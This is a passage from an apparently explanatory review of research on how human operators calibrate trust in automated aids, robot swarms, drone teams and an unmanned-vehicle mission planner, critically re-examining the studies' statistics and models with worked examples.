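On a timed mission, speed matters as well as accuracy. Suppose the operator of the 70% system needs ten seconds to check a recommendation and four to accept it without checking. In ten minutes, the operator could check 60 recommendations and make about 44 correct decisions and 16 wrong ones, or accept 150 without checking and make 105 correct decisions and 45 wrong ones. Checking makes each decision more likely to be correct, but it is worth the time only if a wrong decision does more than about twice as much harm as a correct one does good.

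Most earlier models linked trust to either the reliability or the speed of automation. In *A System Dynamics Model for Human Trust in Automation* (2019), the same three researchers combine the two. A system dynamics model calculates a system's next state from its current one. Such models can simulate how trust and reliance affect each other, and theirs also includes the compromise each operator makes between speed and accuracy.

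A weighted average, much simpler than a system dynamics model, illustrates the compromise:

perceived performance = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × speed

where w is the importance the operator gives to accuracy, between 0 and 1. Say one aid scores 0.95 for accuracy and 0.4 for speed, and another scores 0.7 and 0.9. An operator with w = 0.8 rates them at 0.84 and 0.74 and prefers the accurate one. With w = 0.4 the scores are 0.62 and 0.82, and the operator prefers the fast one. The preference changes when w is two thirds. Two people could thus see exactly the same performance, understand it equally well and still trust different aids.

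This makes calibration harder to judge from reliance alone. An operator who relies on the faster aid despite its errors may have misjudged its accuracy, or may know about the errors and accept them for the speed. If the mission rewards speed, relying on the faster aid is not overreliance. To tell these cases apart, researchers could ask operators how often they think the aid is right and compare their answers with its actual reliability.

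The researchers calibrated and tested the model with data from 33 people who used an automated aid to supervise a swarm on a foraging mission. The simulations closely matched how often people relied on the aid and how many targets they collected. This makes the model useful for comparing designs before anyone builds them, at least for similar missions. The match is weaker evidence that people weigh speed against accuracy as the model assumes, because different mechanisms can produce the same rate of reliance.

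Predicting that rate also isn't enough to predict overreliance, because it counts acceptances of right and wrong advice together. In their review of trust models, Hussein and colleagues argue that performance matters more than trust for its own sake, and that models should help designers study how often people accept wrong advice and refuse good advice. They also observe that most systems that adapt to their operator's trust respond only when it falls, although too much trust can do as much damage as too little.

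### Military operators and a target finder

People do not always respond to a change in reliability as clearly as the participants in the swarm study did. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues tested 22 US Army operators of unmanned aircraft, who averaged about six years' experience. Each spent an hour in a simulator controlling the camera of a single aircraft. The main task was to look for a person in a crowded area. A target finder also sent alerts about armoured vehicles, and the operator had to check each location and report whether a vehicle was there. The alerts were 90% accurate for half the operators and 70% accurate for the rest.

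Wilson and colleagues expected the two groups' trust to differ by one standard deviation, based on earlier experiments. The difference was less than a fifth of that, and neither of two standard trust questionnaires showed a significant effect. For one questionnaire, the report gives t(20) = 3.0 and p = .77, which cannot both be correct. A t value of 0.30 would give that p-value, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.

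The experiment was too small to be conclusive. The researchers planned for 34 operators, but the pandemic interrupted recruitment. With 11 people in each group, they had only about a 60% chance of detecting the effect they expected. The 95% confidence interval implied by the corrected t value runs from about 0.7 standard deviations in favour of the less accurate system to about 1.0 in favour of the more accurate one. The results therefore suggest that the effect was smaller than expected, but they do not quite rule out the original estimate.

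On two individual questions, operators with the 90% system agreed more strongly that it analysed problems consistently and that they would believe it over themselves when uncertain (both p < .05, the first on a one-tailed test). They seem to have noticed the difference in accuracy, although it had little effect on their overall trust.

Wilson and colleagues also report that accuracy affected trust most among tired operators. The gap in trust between the systems was 0.41 points for operators with low fatigue and 5.02 for those with high fatigue. The operators had come to the laboratory after working more than 12 hours that day, so tiredness was a realistic concern. But dividing 22 people by system and by three levels of fatigue leaves an average of fewer than four in each group, and the published categories omit fatigue scores between 2 and 3. The finding is worth testing in another experiment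 but is too uncertain to guide a design.

The study's design may explain much of the contrast with the swarm experiment. Hussein and colleagues' participants worked with recommendations of different reliability and could compare them, while each Army operator used only one system. An operator who gets ten alerts, three of them false, cannot know that another version would have produced only one false alert. The operators also had to check every alert with the camera, so they never had to rely on the system alone and could dismiss a false alarm with little more than a look.

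Wilson and colleagues planned to count how often operators clicked on the suggested targets, but their results cover only ratings.

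## Swarms in which some robots visibly fail

The Army operators could check a false alarm with the camera and move on. A robot that stops or veers off during a mission is harder to deal with, because the operator has to decide what its failure means for the rest of the swarm.

Psychologists have two accounts of how a fault in one component affects people's trust in the others. According to system-wide trust theory, the fault lowers trust in every component, including those that work perfectly. Researchers also call this spread of distrust the pull-down effect, and Mator and Piper call it contagion in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*. According to the component-specific account, people judge each component on its own record. The experiments that Lee and See reviewed fit this account, because a fault in one controller left trust in similar controllers intact.

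For a swarm, the question is complicated by the fact that it can often finish a task without some of its members. How much trust should fall depends on how many spare robots there are. Say n working robots search for 50 targets, and each robot has the same chance q of finding any given target, independently of the rest. The swarm misses a target only if every robot misses it, so on average it finds

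50 × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]

| Chance that one robot finds a given target | 256 working robots | 243 working robots | 128 working robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49.7 targets | 49.6 targets | 46.2 targets |
| 0.2% | 20.1 targets | 19.3 targets | 11.3 targets |

Two swarms that have each lost half their robots could look equally damaged on the screen. In the first row, the loss reduces the number of targets found by 7%, so an operator who called off the search would be making a bad mistake. A large drop in trust is reasonable in the second row, where the reduction is 44%.

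### Six recordings

In 2020, August Capiola and colleagues ran the first of three experiments on swarms in which some robots visibly fail. According to *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions, Reliance Intentions, and Reliance Behaviors* (Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues, 2021), participants watched six recordings of swarms searching for targets. In each, a different share of the robots degraded, from 5% to 50%. Participants could not intervene, and their pay did not depend on the swarm. After each recording, they rated how much they would rely on that swarm in a future search.

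Those intentions were generally lower when more robots had degraded. In the follow-up comparisons, participants were more willing to rely on swarms with 5% or 15% of their robots degraded than on those with 20% or 50%. A note in Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2021), *Is something amiss?*, apparently about the same experiment, adds that the swarms with the most degraded robots got the lowest ratings even though they collected the most targets.

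The visible failures seem to have outweighed the swarm's performance in people's judgments, but there are two reasons for caution. First, everyone saw the same six recordings, one for each share of failed robots, so anything odd about a particular recording would look like an effect of the failures. Second, the question was about a future search, and someone who saw a swarm lose half its robots and still find many targets could sensibly conclude that it had been lucky and would do worse next time.

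### One command after the failure

Hamdan and colleagues then let 23 members of the public steer a simulated swarm of 256 robots. Each participant completed six three-minute searches. One minute into each search, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 50% of the robots (13 to 128 robots) degraded. The participant could then send one heading command at any time or leave the swarm alone. Participants earned 10 cents for every target found.

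After each search, participants used five-point scales to rate the swarm's trustworthiness and their intention to rely on it. Hamdan and colleagues measured actual reliance by how long people waited before changing the heading, and treated a quick change as a possible sign of lost trust.

| Share of robots degraded | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 3.67 | 3.36 | 3.27 | 3.41 | 3.12 | 3.09 |
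| Intention to rely | 3.60 | 3.39 | 3.13 | 3.37 | 3.05 | 3.22 |
| Seconds before the command | 33.3 | 19.1 | 25.0 | 26.0 | 28.5 | 14.2 |

The averages differed in the expected direction, but none of the three effects was significant. The pandemic had cut recruitment short, and the researchers calculated that the experiment could reliably detect only effects that explained at least about 5% of the variation. The effects they observed explained 3% or 4%. So the results contradict the 2020 experiment less than the lack of significance suggests.

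People who found a swarm more trustworthy also said they were more willing to rely on it (r = 0.35). Neither rating was related to how long they waited (r = −0.01 and −0.10).

I would not read much into that last result, because waiting time is a doubtful measure of reliance here.

 

A participant may turn a swarm they trust at once to avoid a no-fly zone, or wait despite distrusting it because they have no better idea. The waits also varied widely. With 5% of the robots degraded, they averaged 33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 43 seconds. Hamdan and colleagues don't explain how they counted participants who sent no command.

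Letting people steer also made the swarms harder to compare. A command sent after five seconds and one sent after a minute lead the robots to different places, and they find different numbers of targets there. Two participants who each lost a quarter of their robots could therefore have watched very different searches.

### Holding the number of targets constant

In *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024) returned to the question with an online study in which each participant rated swarms with different amounts of degradation. This time the researchers controlled statistically for the number of targets found, so in effect they compared swarms that had found the same number.

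Without this control, the effect of seeing failures gets mixed up with the effect of seeing good or bad results. Suppose that losing 45% more of the robots lowers a rating by 0.9 points, and that ten extra targets raise it by 0.2. If the more damaged swarm happens to find ten more targets, its rating will be only 0.7 points lower, which understates the effect of the failures. If it finds ten fewer, the gap will be 1.1 points, which overstates it.

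When the number of targets found was held constant, participants were less willing to rely on swarms with more degraded robots. They also thought these swarms were worse at staying together, at avoiding obstacles, and at exploring the terrain and finding targets. The last judgement would be the best evidence of a mistake if it also held among swarms that had found equally many targets, because it concerns what the swarm had just done rather than what it might do next.

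Visible features do not always have such an effect. In *Towards understanding the impact of swarm motion on human trust* (2025), 20 novices used a swarm that ran an automated cloakroom and moved either in a grid or more organically. Motion affected how predictable the swarm seemed, but performance and reliability were the main influences on trust. The swarm performed equally well in both conditions, so comparing them can show only that the style of motion mattered little. Operators can learn something about what a swarm can do from seeing a failed robot, but may not from seeing robots move in a grid. This difference may partly explain the earlier finding that trust ratings followed a search swarm's appearance.

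Capiola and colleagues recommend that designers show both the swarm's performance and its health, so that people don't abandon a working swarm or trust a failing one. A count of failed robots would not be enough, because 128 failures can result in the loss of either 7% or 44% of the targets. An accurate estimate of what the remaining robots can achieve would be more useful.

### Ratings of a swarm and ratings of its robots

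Capiola and colleagues take their results as support for system-wide trust, but ratings of a whole swarm can't easily separate the two accounts. Suppose an operator trusts each of ten robots at 8 out of 10, lowers that to 2 for any robot that fails, and rates the swarm by averaging the ten scores. One failure brings the swarm's rating down to 7.4 and five bring it down to 5, even though the operator trusts the working robots as much as before. To tell whether distrust had spread, researchers would need ratings of the working robots alone.

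Judging robots separately also requires knowing which ones have failed. In *Is something amiss?*, online participants watched 21 half-minute simulations of flocking swarms and tried to detect and estimate the degradation. The share of degraded robots affected their detection, accuracy and confidence, but not in the linear way the researchers expected. In *Detecting and classifying degradation in robotic swarms*, Bullock, Noyes and colleagues also asked people to decide whether the degradation came from faulty or malicious robots, and found that accuracy depended on the kind of degradation.

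How much operators should distrust the rest of a swarm depends on why one robot failed. A broken wheel on one robot is little reason to distrust its neighbours, but an attacker who has corrupted one robot's software may well have reached others. Hamdan and colleagues told their participants only that the swarm might meet "unexpected countermeasures", so they suggest varying the explanation people receive for a failure.

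### Fighter pilots and four drones

Joseph Lyons and colleagues asked about individual aircraft in *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes the experiment. Thirteen experienced fighter pilots, some active and some retired, flew six scenarios in an immersive cockpit simulator. In each, they supervised four drones, watched for errors, reported unusual behaviour and chose one drone to strike a ground target. Four scenarios included an unreliable drone, and the other two had only reliable ones.

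Each pilot therefore judged 24 drones. If each of the four scenarios had one unreliable drone, 12 reliable drones flew in a group with an unreliable one and 8 flew in entirely reliable groups. If trust were system-wide, pilots would be expected to trust the 12 less than the 8. They did not trust them significantly less, which favours component-specific trust.

The conditions made it fairly easy to judge each drone separately. There were only four, the pilots were told to look for errors, and they had to choose one drone for the strike, so they needed to know which was unreliable. An operator watching 256 robots shown as dots on a screen has no time to form an opinion of each one, and little reason to. The drones were also closer to a multi-robot team than to a swarm in the narrow sense.

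Dolan attributes the pilots' ability to judge the drones separately to their expertise. That may be right, but without a comparison group of novices in the same simulator, it is unclear whether experience or the task made the difference. Lyons and colleagues also gave the drones different names and suggested that they had different capabilities, to see if this would help pilots judge them separately. It had no noticeable effect, though the pilots may already have been doing this well enough to leave little room for improvement.

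Thirteen pilots are too few to rule out the pull-down effect. In a simple paired comparison, a sample that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, and a smaller effect on trust could still matter on a mission. Lyons says only that "we found no evidence" of contamination, and asks for replication. The study's real operators and realistic task are strengths that are rare in this literature. Abbass and Mostaghim point out that most experiments on people and swarms use simulated swarms with simple autonomy, and that it is unclear whether the findings carry over to more complex systems.

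Unreliable drones also raised the pilots' workload, and pilots who trusted a drone more reported a lower workload. Judging each robot separately therefore leaves an operator less attention for the mission, and with a large enough swarm a single overall judgement may be the only practical option.

### Limiting a failed drone's influence

In a true swarm, operators can also be right to distrust more robots than the ones that visibly fail. When robots average their motion with that of their neighbours, they pass on errors, so one failure can make healthy robots behave badly. Pang and Liu (2020) tested Trust-R, a method for containing the spread of these errors, in *Trust-Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System*.

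Ordinary control is the plain averaging described earlier. Trust-R instead gives the robot and each neighbour a weight

wₖ = fₖ / (sum of f over the robot and its neighbours)

where f is the quality of the link. For robots close together, f is the average of the two robots' trust levels, multiplied by a factor meant to reduce the influence of faulty robots. It falls as they move apart.

For example, a robot has three neighbours, one of which has failed and points 80 degrees off course. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the robots average their headings. With equal weights, the robot turns 20 degrees off course in one round. If the working robots have a trust level of 1 and the failed one has 0, the link to the failed robot still has a quality of 0.5, because f averages the two trust levels, and the robot turns about 11 degrees off course. If the extra factor cuts that link's quality to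 a fifth, the error is under 3 degrees. The failed robot has this effect every round, so the leaders, which know the destination, still have to steer the group back.

Pang and Liu tested the method with six simulated drones, one of which had a degraded motor. In one scenario the drones moved on to a new inspection after finishing the last, and in the other they broke off an inspection to go to a car accident. Fifty paid online volunteers watched videos of the drones with and without Trust-R and rated their trust from 1 to 5.

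| | New inspection, ordinary control | New inspection, Trust-R | Car accident, ordinary control | Car accident, Trust-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust | 1.94 | 3.83 | 2.18 | 4.08 |
| Heading error, degrees | 40 | 3 | 19 | 4 |
| Final distance from the target, metres | 20.6 | 2.0 | 9.8 | 3.2 |

Both differences in trust were significant (p < .001) and justified, since the drones flew much closer to their targets. The low ratings under ordinary control were also justified, because one drone's bad motor had sent the whole group of six off course. An operator who kept trusting the group because the other five drones were sound would have been overrelying on it.

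Trust-R depends on identifying which drones to distrust, and Pang and Liu expect the operator to help by rating individual robots. In the first scenario, under ordinary control, 51% of their volunteers identified the part of the group that contained the failed drone, but only 11% picked out the drone itself, compared with the 17% expected from choosing one of six at random. The volunteers nevertheless rated their confidence in identifying failed robots at 3.75 out of 5, close to "easy". If an operator marked a healthy drone as faulty, Trust-R would reduce the influence of good information and leave the influence of the drone with the bad motor largely intact.

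Containing a fault also makes it harder to notice. Volunteers reported faults less often with Trust-R, although the motor was still degraded. In the car-accident scenario, they trusted the group less when the motor was worse, but only under ordinary control. This hardly matters for reaching a target, but if a later task needed six working drones, the operator would overestimate the group unless the system also reported the failure.

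Pang and Liu write that Trust-R "restored" trust, but they compared separate videos, so their volunteers did not watch a swarm fail, recover and regain their trust. The method's forerunner, *Trust Repair in Human-Swarm Teams* (2019), aims to restore trust "to an appropriate level", a better goal than simply raising it. Testing whether it meets that goal would also require following the same people over time.

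### Losing trust and regaining it

The simple trust equation given earlier has one time constant, so trust falls and recovers at the same speed. Many people suspect that operators lose trust quickly and gain it slowly. If so, an operator could keep overriding a swarm long after someone had repaired it.

*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) allows the two speeds to differ. It builds on the team's paper from earlier that year, *Asymmetrical trust modeling for human-robot swarm interactions*, which represents operator and swarm as a feedback loop. Each sends the other an update only after a noticeable change. The newer paper fits a model of this kind to data from 51 people and groups them by how their trust responds.

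Participants supervised a ring of simulated robots that searched a 50-kilometre square for 30 survivors. They could widen the ring to search faster or narrow it to detect survivors more surely, and did subtractions on the side. They reported changes in trust in steps of five percentage points, and the simulation paused if they had reported nothing for 45 seconds. The model is

T(k+1) = A·T(k) + B·P(k) + G

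where T is trust in per cent and P compares the recent rate of finding survivors with a benchmark based on the longer-term rate. A, B and G take one set of values when P is negative and another when it is not. The closer A is to 1, the more slowly trust settles at a new level.

Williams and colleagues sorted participants into three groups by their two values of A. The pessimistic group (32.6%) lost trust quickly and regained it slowly, the optimistic group (8.2%) did the reverse, and the ambivalent group (59.2%) showed little difference. These percentages fit 16, 4 and 29 people out of 49, so two participants seem to be missing from the count. The sorting method produces however many groups the researchers request, even if people's responses vary smoothly, so the three groups may not be distinct types of person.

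The labels are also less clear than they sound. In the pessimistic group's model, a person with 90% trust loses about 0.15 points per step when the swarm is just below the benchmark and gains almost nothing when it is just above, as expected. But at 60% trust, trust rises in both cases, and about twice as fast when the swarm is doing worse. A determines how fast trust approaches a level that depends on both A and G. For this group, that level is about 78% during slightly poor performance, so trust below 78% rises.

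In the ambivalent group, B is 24.2 for performance below the benchmark and 8.9 for performance above it, so a shortfall changes trust almost three times as much as an equally large success. Many people in this group may therefore also react more strongly to bad news than to good, and the 32.6% figure probably understates how common some form of asymmetry is.

No robots visibly failed in this study. Participants watched a healthy swarm find survivors at a varying rate, which is much less disappointing than watching half the swarm fail. Williams and colleagues fitted the models to one session and tested them on the next. The largest errors of the individual models exceeded those of the pessimistic and optimistic group models, which they attribute to participants responding differently the second time. A system that learned in one mission how quickly its operator forgives a fault might therefore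 be wrong about the same operator in the next.

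## A mission planner whose prompts operators could ignore

Operators who disagree with a system's plans can also lose trust in it, even when it has no visible fault. Cummings, Clare and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied this with a simulator in which one person supervises four unmanned vehicles: two search aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, 2013) describes the simulator in detail. The vehicles look for moving targets, track the ones they find and attack hostile ones if the operator approves. The operator also identifies each new target, answers chat messages and can place search tasks on the map to draw vehicles to neglected areas.

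A planning algorithm proposes a schedule for dividing the work. When the operator accepts it, the vehicles receive a prioritized list of tasks and divide the tasks among themselves. The vehicles are a multi-robot team rather than a swarm in the narrow sense, but as with a swarm, the operator sets goals for the group and cannot send a particular vehicle to a particular place.

### From the alert to the decision

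When the planner has a new schedule ready, a "Replan" button turns green and flashes, and an alert sounds. An operator who is identifying a target can carry on, and the vehicles will keep to the old schedule. Unlike the search swarm that recommended handing over control, the planner has no countdown that forces a change.

If the operator clicks the button, a second screen shows the current schedule, the proposed one and a working copy of the proposal. For each, it shows how much of the map the vehicles would search and what percentage of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks they would do. If the proposal covers more ground but leaves out a search the operator wants, the operator can drag that search into the working copy. The planner fits it in if it can, and the display shows the effect on everything else. The operator then accepts the working copy, or cancels and keeps the old schedule.

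Cancelling has the same effect on the vehicles as ignoring the prompt, but only an operator who cancels has seen the new schedule and compared it with the old one.

The meaning of a prompt also depends on what triggers it. In one version of the simulator, the alert sounds when the planner finds a schedule that it scores at least 5% higher than the current one. In another, it sounds at fixed intervals, so the operator can't tell from the alert alone how much better the new schedule is, and may lose little by ignoring it.

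### Prompts at three rates

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, compared three rates of replanning. Rapid replanning could cause a high workload and eventually poorer performance. Operators who worked with the planner did better than those who ignored its prompts and replanned rapidly on their own. Ignoring the prompts in this way increased the operators' workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

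Clare reports a demanding experiment with the same simulator, in which prompts came every 30 or 45 seconds. He measured workload as the share of time that operators spent on tasks other than watching. Identifying targets, answering messages and approving attacks took up about 45% of their time, not counting scheduling. With prompts every 30 seconds, operators were busy more than 70% of the time for almost the whole mission. With prompts every 45 seconds, they exceeded 70% only briefly at the start. Despite the extra work, performance did not differ significantly between the two intervals.

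These operators also replanned more often than the system prompted them to. The errors Clare reports for his model's predictions imply that they replanned about five times every two minutes with the shorter interval and about four times with the longer one, while the system prompted them only 4 and 2.7 times. A count of replans therefore can't show how many prompts people followed. Someone who ignored every prompt but replanned four times would have the same count as someone who replanned in response to four prompts.

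Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) let operators adjust the rate of prompts in a follow-up study, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Real-time Replanning of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*. Most did, but the rate they started with influenced the rates they chose, so their choices were not based only on how often they thought the mission needed a new schedule.

### Did ignoring the prompts do the harm?

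Because the experimenters set the prompt rate, the 2010 experiment can show that faster replanning raised workload and lowered performance. It gives weaker evidence that ignoring prompts did harm, since the experimenters did not control who ignored them. Struggling with the other tasks might have caused an operator both to miss prompts and to perform badly. Cummings and colleagues also found that poor performance was associated with negative attitudes towards unmanned aircraft, and that people with video-game experience collaborated more with the planner and performed better. Either group might have differed from the other operators in ways unrelated to the prompts.

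The operators who performed worst both ignored prompts and replanned rapidly. The rapid replanning may have done more harm. For example, if a vehicle is 60 seconds from a search area when a new schedule sends it back the other way, and another schedule reverses that 30 seconds later, the vehicle needs another 30 seconds to return to where it first turned around. It has then lost a minute without getting closer to either place. This is similar to giving a swarm a new command before it has settled after the last one.

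However, frequent replanning is not always harmful. Clare analysed 60 missions by 30 people in an easier experiment, where prompts came only when the planner found a better schedule. In the 11 missions that covered the most ground, operators replanned more often than in the 26 that covered the least (p = .003). They also spent less time on each schedule (p = .022) and created more search tasks (p < .001).

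Researchers could use a simulator to test directly whether ignoring prompts hurt performance. Each time an operator ignored a prompt, the simulator could save the state of the mission, then run it forward once with the old schedule and once with the new one. If the new schedule usually did better, ignoring it was underreliance that hurt performance. If the two did equally well, the poor results must have had another cause.

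### Quotations from earlier users

In the same analysis of 60 missions, operators were less satisfied with the planner's schedules after the missions that covered the most ground than after those that covered the least (p = .007). This suggests that operators did better when they trusted the planner less, but they gave these ratings after the missions, and those who had spent the mission correcting the planner had seen more of its flaws. To find out whether trust affects performance, researchers have to change operators' trust before the mission starts.

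Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015) report such an attempt in *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*. Clare's thesis gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. The 48 participants were all students or researchers. After a tutorial, a third of them read six favourable quotations from earlier users, who called the planner fast, intuitive and smart. Another third read six complaints, for instance that the planner made poor decisions, and the rest read nothing. Each person then completed two 20-minute missions and rated their trust every two minutes.

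During the missions, people who had read the praise rated their trust 15% higher than those who had read nothing (p = .009) and 24% higher than those who had read the complaints (p < .001). The complaints did not significantly lower trust compared with reading nothing (p = .30). By the end of the experiment, trust no longer differed significantly among the three groups, which suggests that experience with the planner had replaced what people had read as the basis for their trust.

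Area covered, the main measure of performance, did not differ significantly between the groups. The complaints may also have done some harm. In 14 of the 96 missions, the operator attacked a friendly target or attacked against orders, and 11 of the 14 came from the group that had read the complaints. If each such mission were equally likely to fall in any group, a split this uneven would occur about twice in a thousand times. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure implies, because each person flew two missions and might have repeated a mistake. The group that had read the complaints also answered two of the chat questions more slowly than the group that had read the praise, and Clare suggests that its members had less attention to spare.

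### Why gamers may have responded differently

Eighteen participants played video games at least weekly. They began by trusting the planner more than the other participants did but ended at about the same level. Among these frequent players, the six who had read the praise rated their trust 35% higher than the five who had read the complaints, and covered 10% less ground. Those who had read the complaints replanned more often (p = .015) and created more search tasks (p = .036). Among people who seldom or never played, the quotations changed trust ratings but not behaviour or performance.

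The 2015 paper's conclusion that changing trust "had a substantial impact on system performance" is too strong. The 10% difference was not significant by the usual standard (p = .086), even though the test treated 22 missions by 11 people as independent. Clare also reports p = .046 for a subset of 16 missions, but the smaller sample makes this result less convincing. The researchers' preplanned comparison of all 48 people found no effect on area covered.

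Gamers did better in 2010 because they worked with the planner, but trusting it too much may have hurt them in the later experiment. These findings can both be true if the experiments exposed different mistakes. Accepting the planner's prompts helped people avoid needless replanning. Covering more ground in the later experiment often required them to notice neglected areas and add search tasks, and a readiness to go along with the planner could make them less likely to do so.

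Accepting every schedule was a mediocre strategy. Clare ran one mission in which the operator approved every schedule and added no search tasks, and the vehicles covered 56.2% of the area. Participants in the later experiment averaged 63.0%. They covered more than 56.2% in 80 of their 96 missions and less in the other 16.

### A loop from expectations to interventions

Clare built a model of how an operator's trust and interventions affect each other. The operator compares how fast the vehicles seem to be covering ground with how fast they should be:

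gap = (expected performance − perceived performance) / expected performance

A wide gap makes the planner seem less capable. Trust then moves gradually towards this perceived capability, as in the simple trust equation given earlier. The less operators trust the planner, the more search tasks they create. The extra tasks usually help the vehicles cover new ground faster, which narrows the gap. Operators' expectations also drift slowly towards what they have been seeing.

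Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Perceived capability is 100% minus twice the gap. Every two minutes, trust moves halfway towards that level, and expectations move a fifth of the way towards perceived performance. At 80% trust, the operator creates two search tasks in two minutes. Each ten-point fall in trust adds one more, which raises the search speed by half a cell per second. (The simulator divides the map into small cells.)

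| | First two minutes | Next two minutes | Next two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected speed, cells per second | 5.00 | 4.80 | 4.74 |
| Perceived speed, cells per second | 4.00 | 4.50 | 4.06 |
| Gap | 20% | 6% | 14% |
| Trust, starting from 80% | 70% | 79% | 75% |
| Search tasks in the next two minutes | 3.0 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

The disappointing start lowers trust, so the operator steps in more and the search speeds up. Although the planner has not changed, the operator then credits it with the improvement, trusts it more and steps in less, and the search slows down again.

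Now suppose the extra search tasks make no difference and the speed stays at 4. Trust falls to 68% after four minutes, then climbs back to 78% by the tenth minute. It recovers because the operator has come to expect less, even though the search is no faster. An operator who rightly lost trust in a poor planner could therefore regain it without good reason.

In the full model, the links are nonlinear, and the value of interventions drops steeply once the operator is busy more than 70% of the time. Below that point, lower trust improves performance, because this planner is imperfect and people can usually help it. Clare notes that this assumption would not hold everywhere, since some decentralised algorithms need time to stabilise. A distrustful operator who kept intervening in such a swarm could worsen its performance.

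### How well the model holds up

The ratings from the 2013 thesis support parts of the loop. Operators expected more than they thought they were getting, the gap widened to about 10% during the mission, and trust fell. Operators in the missions that covered the most ground started with moderate trust and kept it, while those in the missions that covered the least started with more trust and lost it during the mission (p = .006 for the difference in pattern).

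But an attempt to change expectations did not work as the model predicted. Participants could see a graph of the area covered so far, with a line that supposedly showed the average of earlier users. The line ended at 53.2% for half of them and at 76.6% for the other half. The higher line should have raised expectations, widened the gap, lowered trust and led people to step in more. Instead, people with the higher line reported lower expectations and less confidence in their own performance. Their trust and the area they covered did not differ significantly from the other group's. One participant complained that most of the search "was out of my control". The model does not account for operators who see a large gap and give up.

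The quotations were a less decisive test of the link between trust and performance. The model predicted 68.6% coverage after complaints, 62.7% after no quotations and 60.3% after praise. These predictions were based on complaints lowering initial trust by 23%, but the complaints did not lower it significantly. The lack of a difference in area covered is therefore only partial evidence against the link.

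Clare reports that the model accounted for at least 93% of the variation in area covered over time in the experiment with timed prompts. Coverage always rises quickly and then levels off, so this is less impressive than it sounds. In the mission where the operator accepted everything, the model accounted for 99% of the variation in coverage with the operator's contribution set to zero, which meant it didn't use trust. The model accounted for only 36% or 37% of the variation in workload. Hussein and Abbass mention that it also predicted performance in simulated urban search and rescue to within 2.3%, though Clare had first adapted it to that task.

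The model also includes little about prompts. It ties the rate of replanning to the rate of creating search tasks, and Clare entered the replanning rate as a fixed number for the experiment with timed prompts. The model can therefore estimate how often a distrustful operator will step in, but not which prompts that operator will ignore.

### Distrust, overload and sound judgment

An operator may ignore a prompt because they distrust the planner, are too busy, or have information the planner lacks, and the command log would look the same in each case.

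The third reason is a real possibility. Cummings, How and colleagues warn in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* that planners can fail to respond to unexpected events. Clare, Cummings and colleagues add in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* that such algorithms typically consider only the variables their designers identified, and give those variables set weights.

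For example, suppose a planner weights searching at 0.7 and tracking at 0.3. The current schedule scores 60 for searching and 80 for tracking, or 66 overall. A new one scores 75 and 60, or 70.5 overall, almost 7% better, so the alert sounds. But the operator has just learned from a chat message that tracking now matters most. With the weights reversed, the current schedule scores 74 and the new one 64.5. The operator is right to keep the current schedule, at least until they have changed the planner's weights.

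Operators can also wrongly think they know better than the planner. In the experiment with quotations, 35% of participants said they wanted to assign vehicles to tasks themselves because they disagreed with the planner. Clare points out that the planner may have been allowing for fuel, speed or a vehicle's capabilities, which they had not considered. Operators who never open the new schedule can only be acting on something they already know, such as a change of orders, or on their past experience of the planner, not on a flaw they found in the schedule.

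Overload can also lead operators to trust the planner instead of ignoring its prompts. One participant wrote that when a lot was happening, "it was easier to just trust" the planner. A busy operator may leave one prompt unanswered, then accept the next schedule while barely checking it. Leaving the prompt unanswered is underreliance if the proposed schedule was good, and accepting the next one is overreliance if it was bad.

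An experiment could separate the three reasons by varying the number of other tasks and planting flaws in some of the schedules.

| Reason | Schedules the operator would turn down or leave unopened | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust | Good and bad ones alike, even at quiet moments | Evidence of how well the planner has done |
| Overload | Those that arrive when other tasks are pressing | Fewer prompts, or prompts at quieter moments |
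| Sound judgment | Mostly those that conflict with something the operator knows | A quick way to give the planner the missing information |

The wrong remedy could do harm. Reassuring an operator who has spotted a real flaw would encourage overreliance, and sending more prompts to an overloaded operator would add to the workload that made them miss earlier ones.

The reasons can also overlap. An operator who distrusts the planner may create more search tasks, become busy, and then miss a prompt they would have been willing to consider. Researchers who looked only at the operator's workload at that moment would attribute the missed prompt to overload. To see that distrust came first, they would need trust ratings from before the workload rose.

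## Assistants that explain their recommendations

Some operators who disagreed with the mission planner might have accepted more of its good schedules if it had shown the reasons for them. Reasons could also help operators reject bad advice, for instance when a reason is out of date or leaves out something they know.

Researchers often describe explanations using a transparency model that Jessie Chen and colleagues published in 2014. At the first level, the system shows its goal. The second level adds the system's reasons, and the third adds what it predicts will happen and how uncertain that prediction is.

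Two research programmes, RoboLeader and IMPACT, tested these levels with people who supervised several vehicles. The vehicles followed planned routes or carried out assigned missions, so neither programme tested a true swarm, in which the group's behaviour arises from local rules.

### A convoy and its detours

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) asked participants to guide a convoy through a simulated town with help from RoboLeader, software that directs a small group of robots for an operator. The convoy consisted of the participant's own vehicle, an unmanned ground vehicle and an unmanned aircraft. Map icons marked possible hazards along the planned route, such as a bomb, fog or heavy traffic. Messages from a commander then confirmed that a hazard was real or reported that it had cleared.

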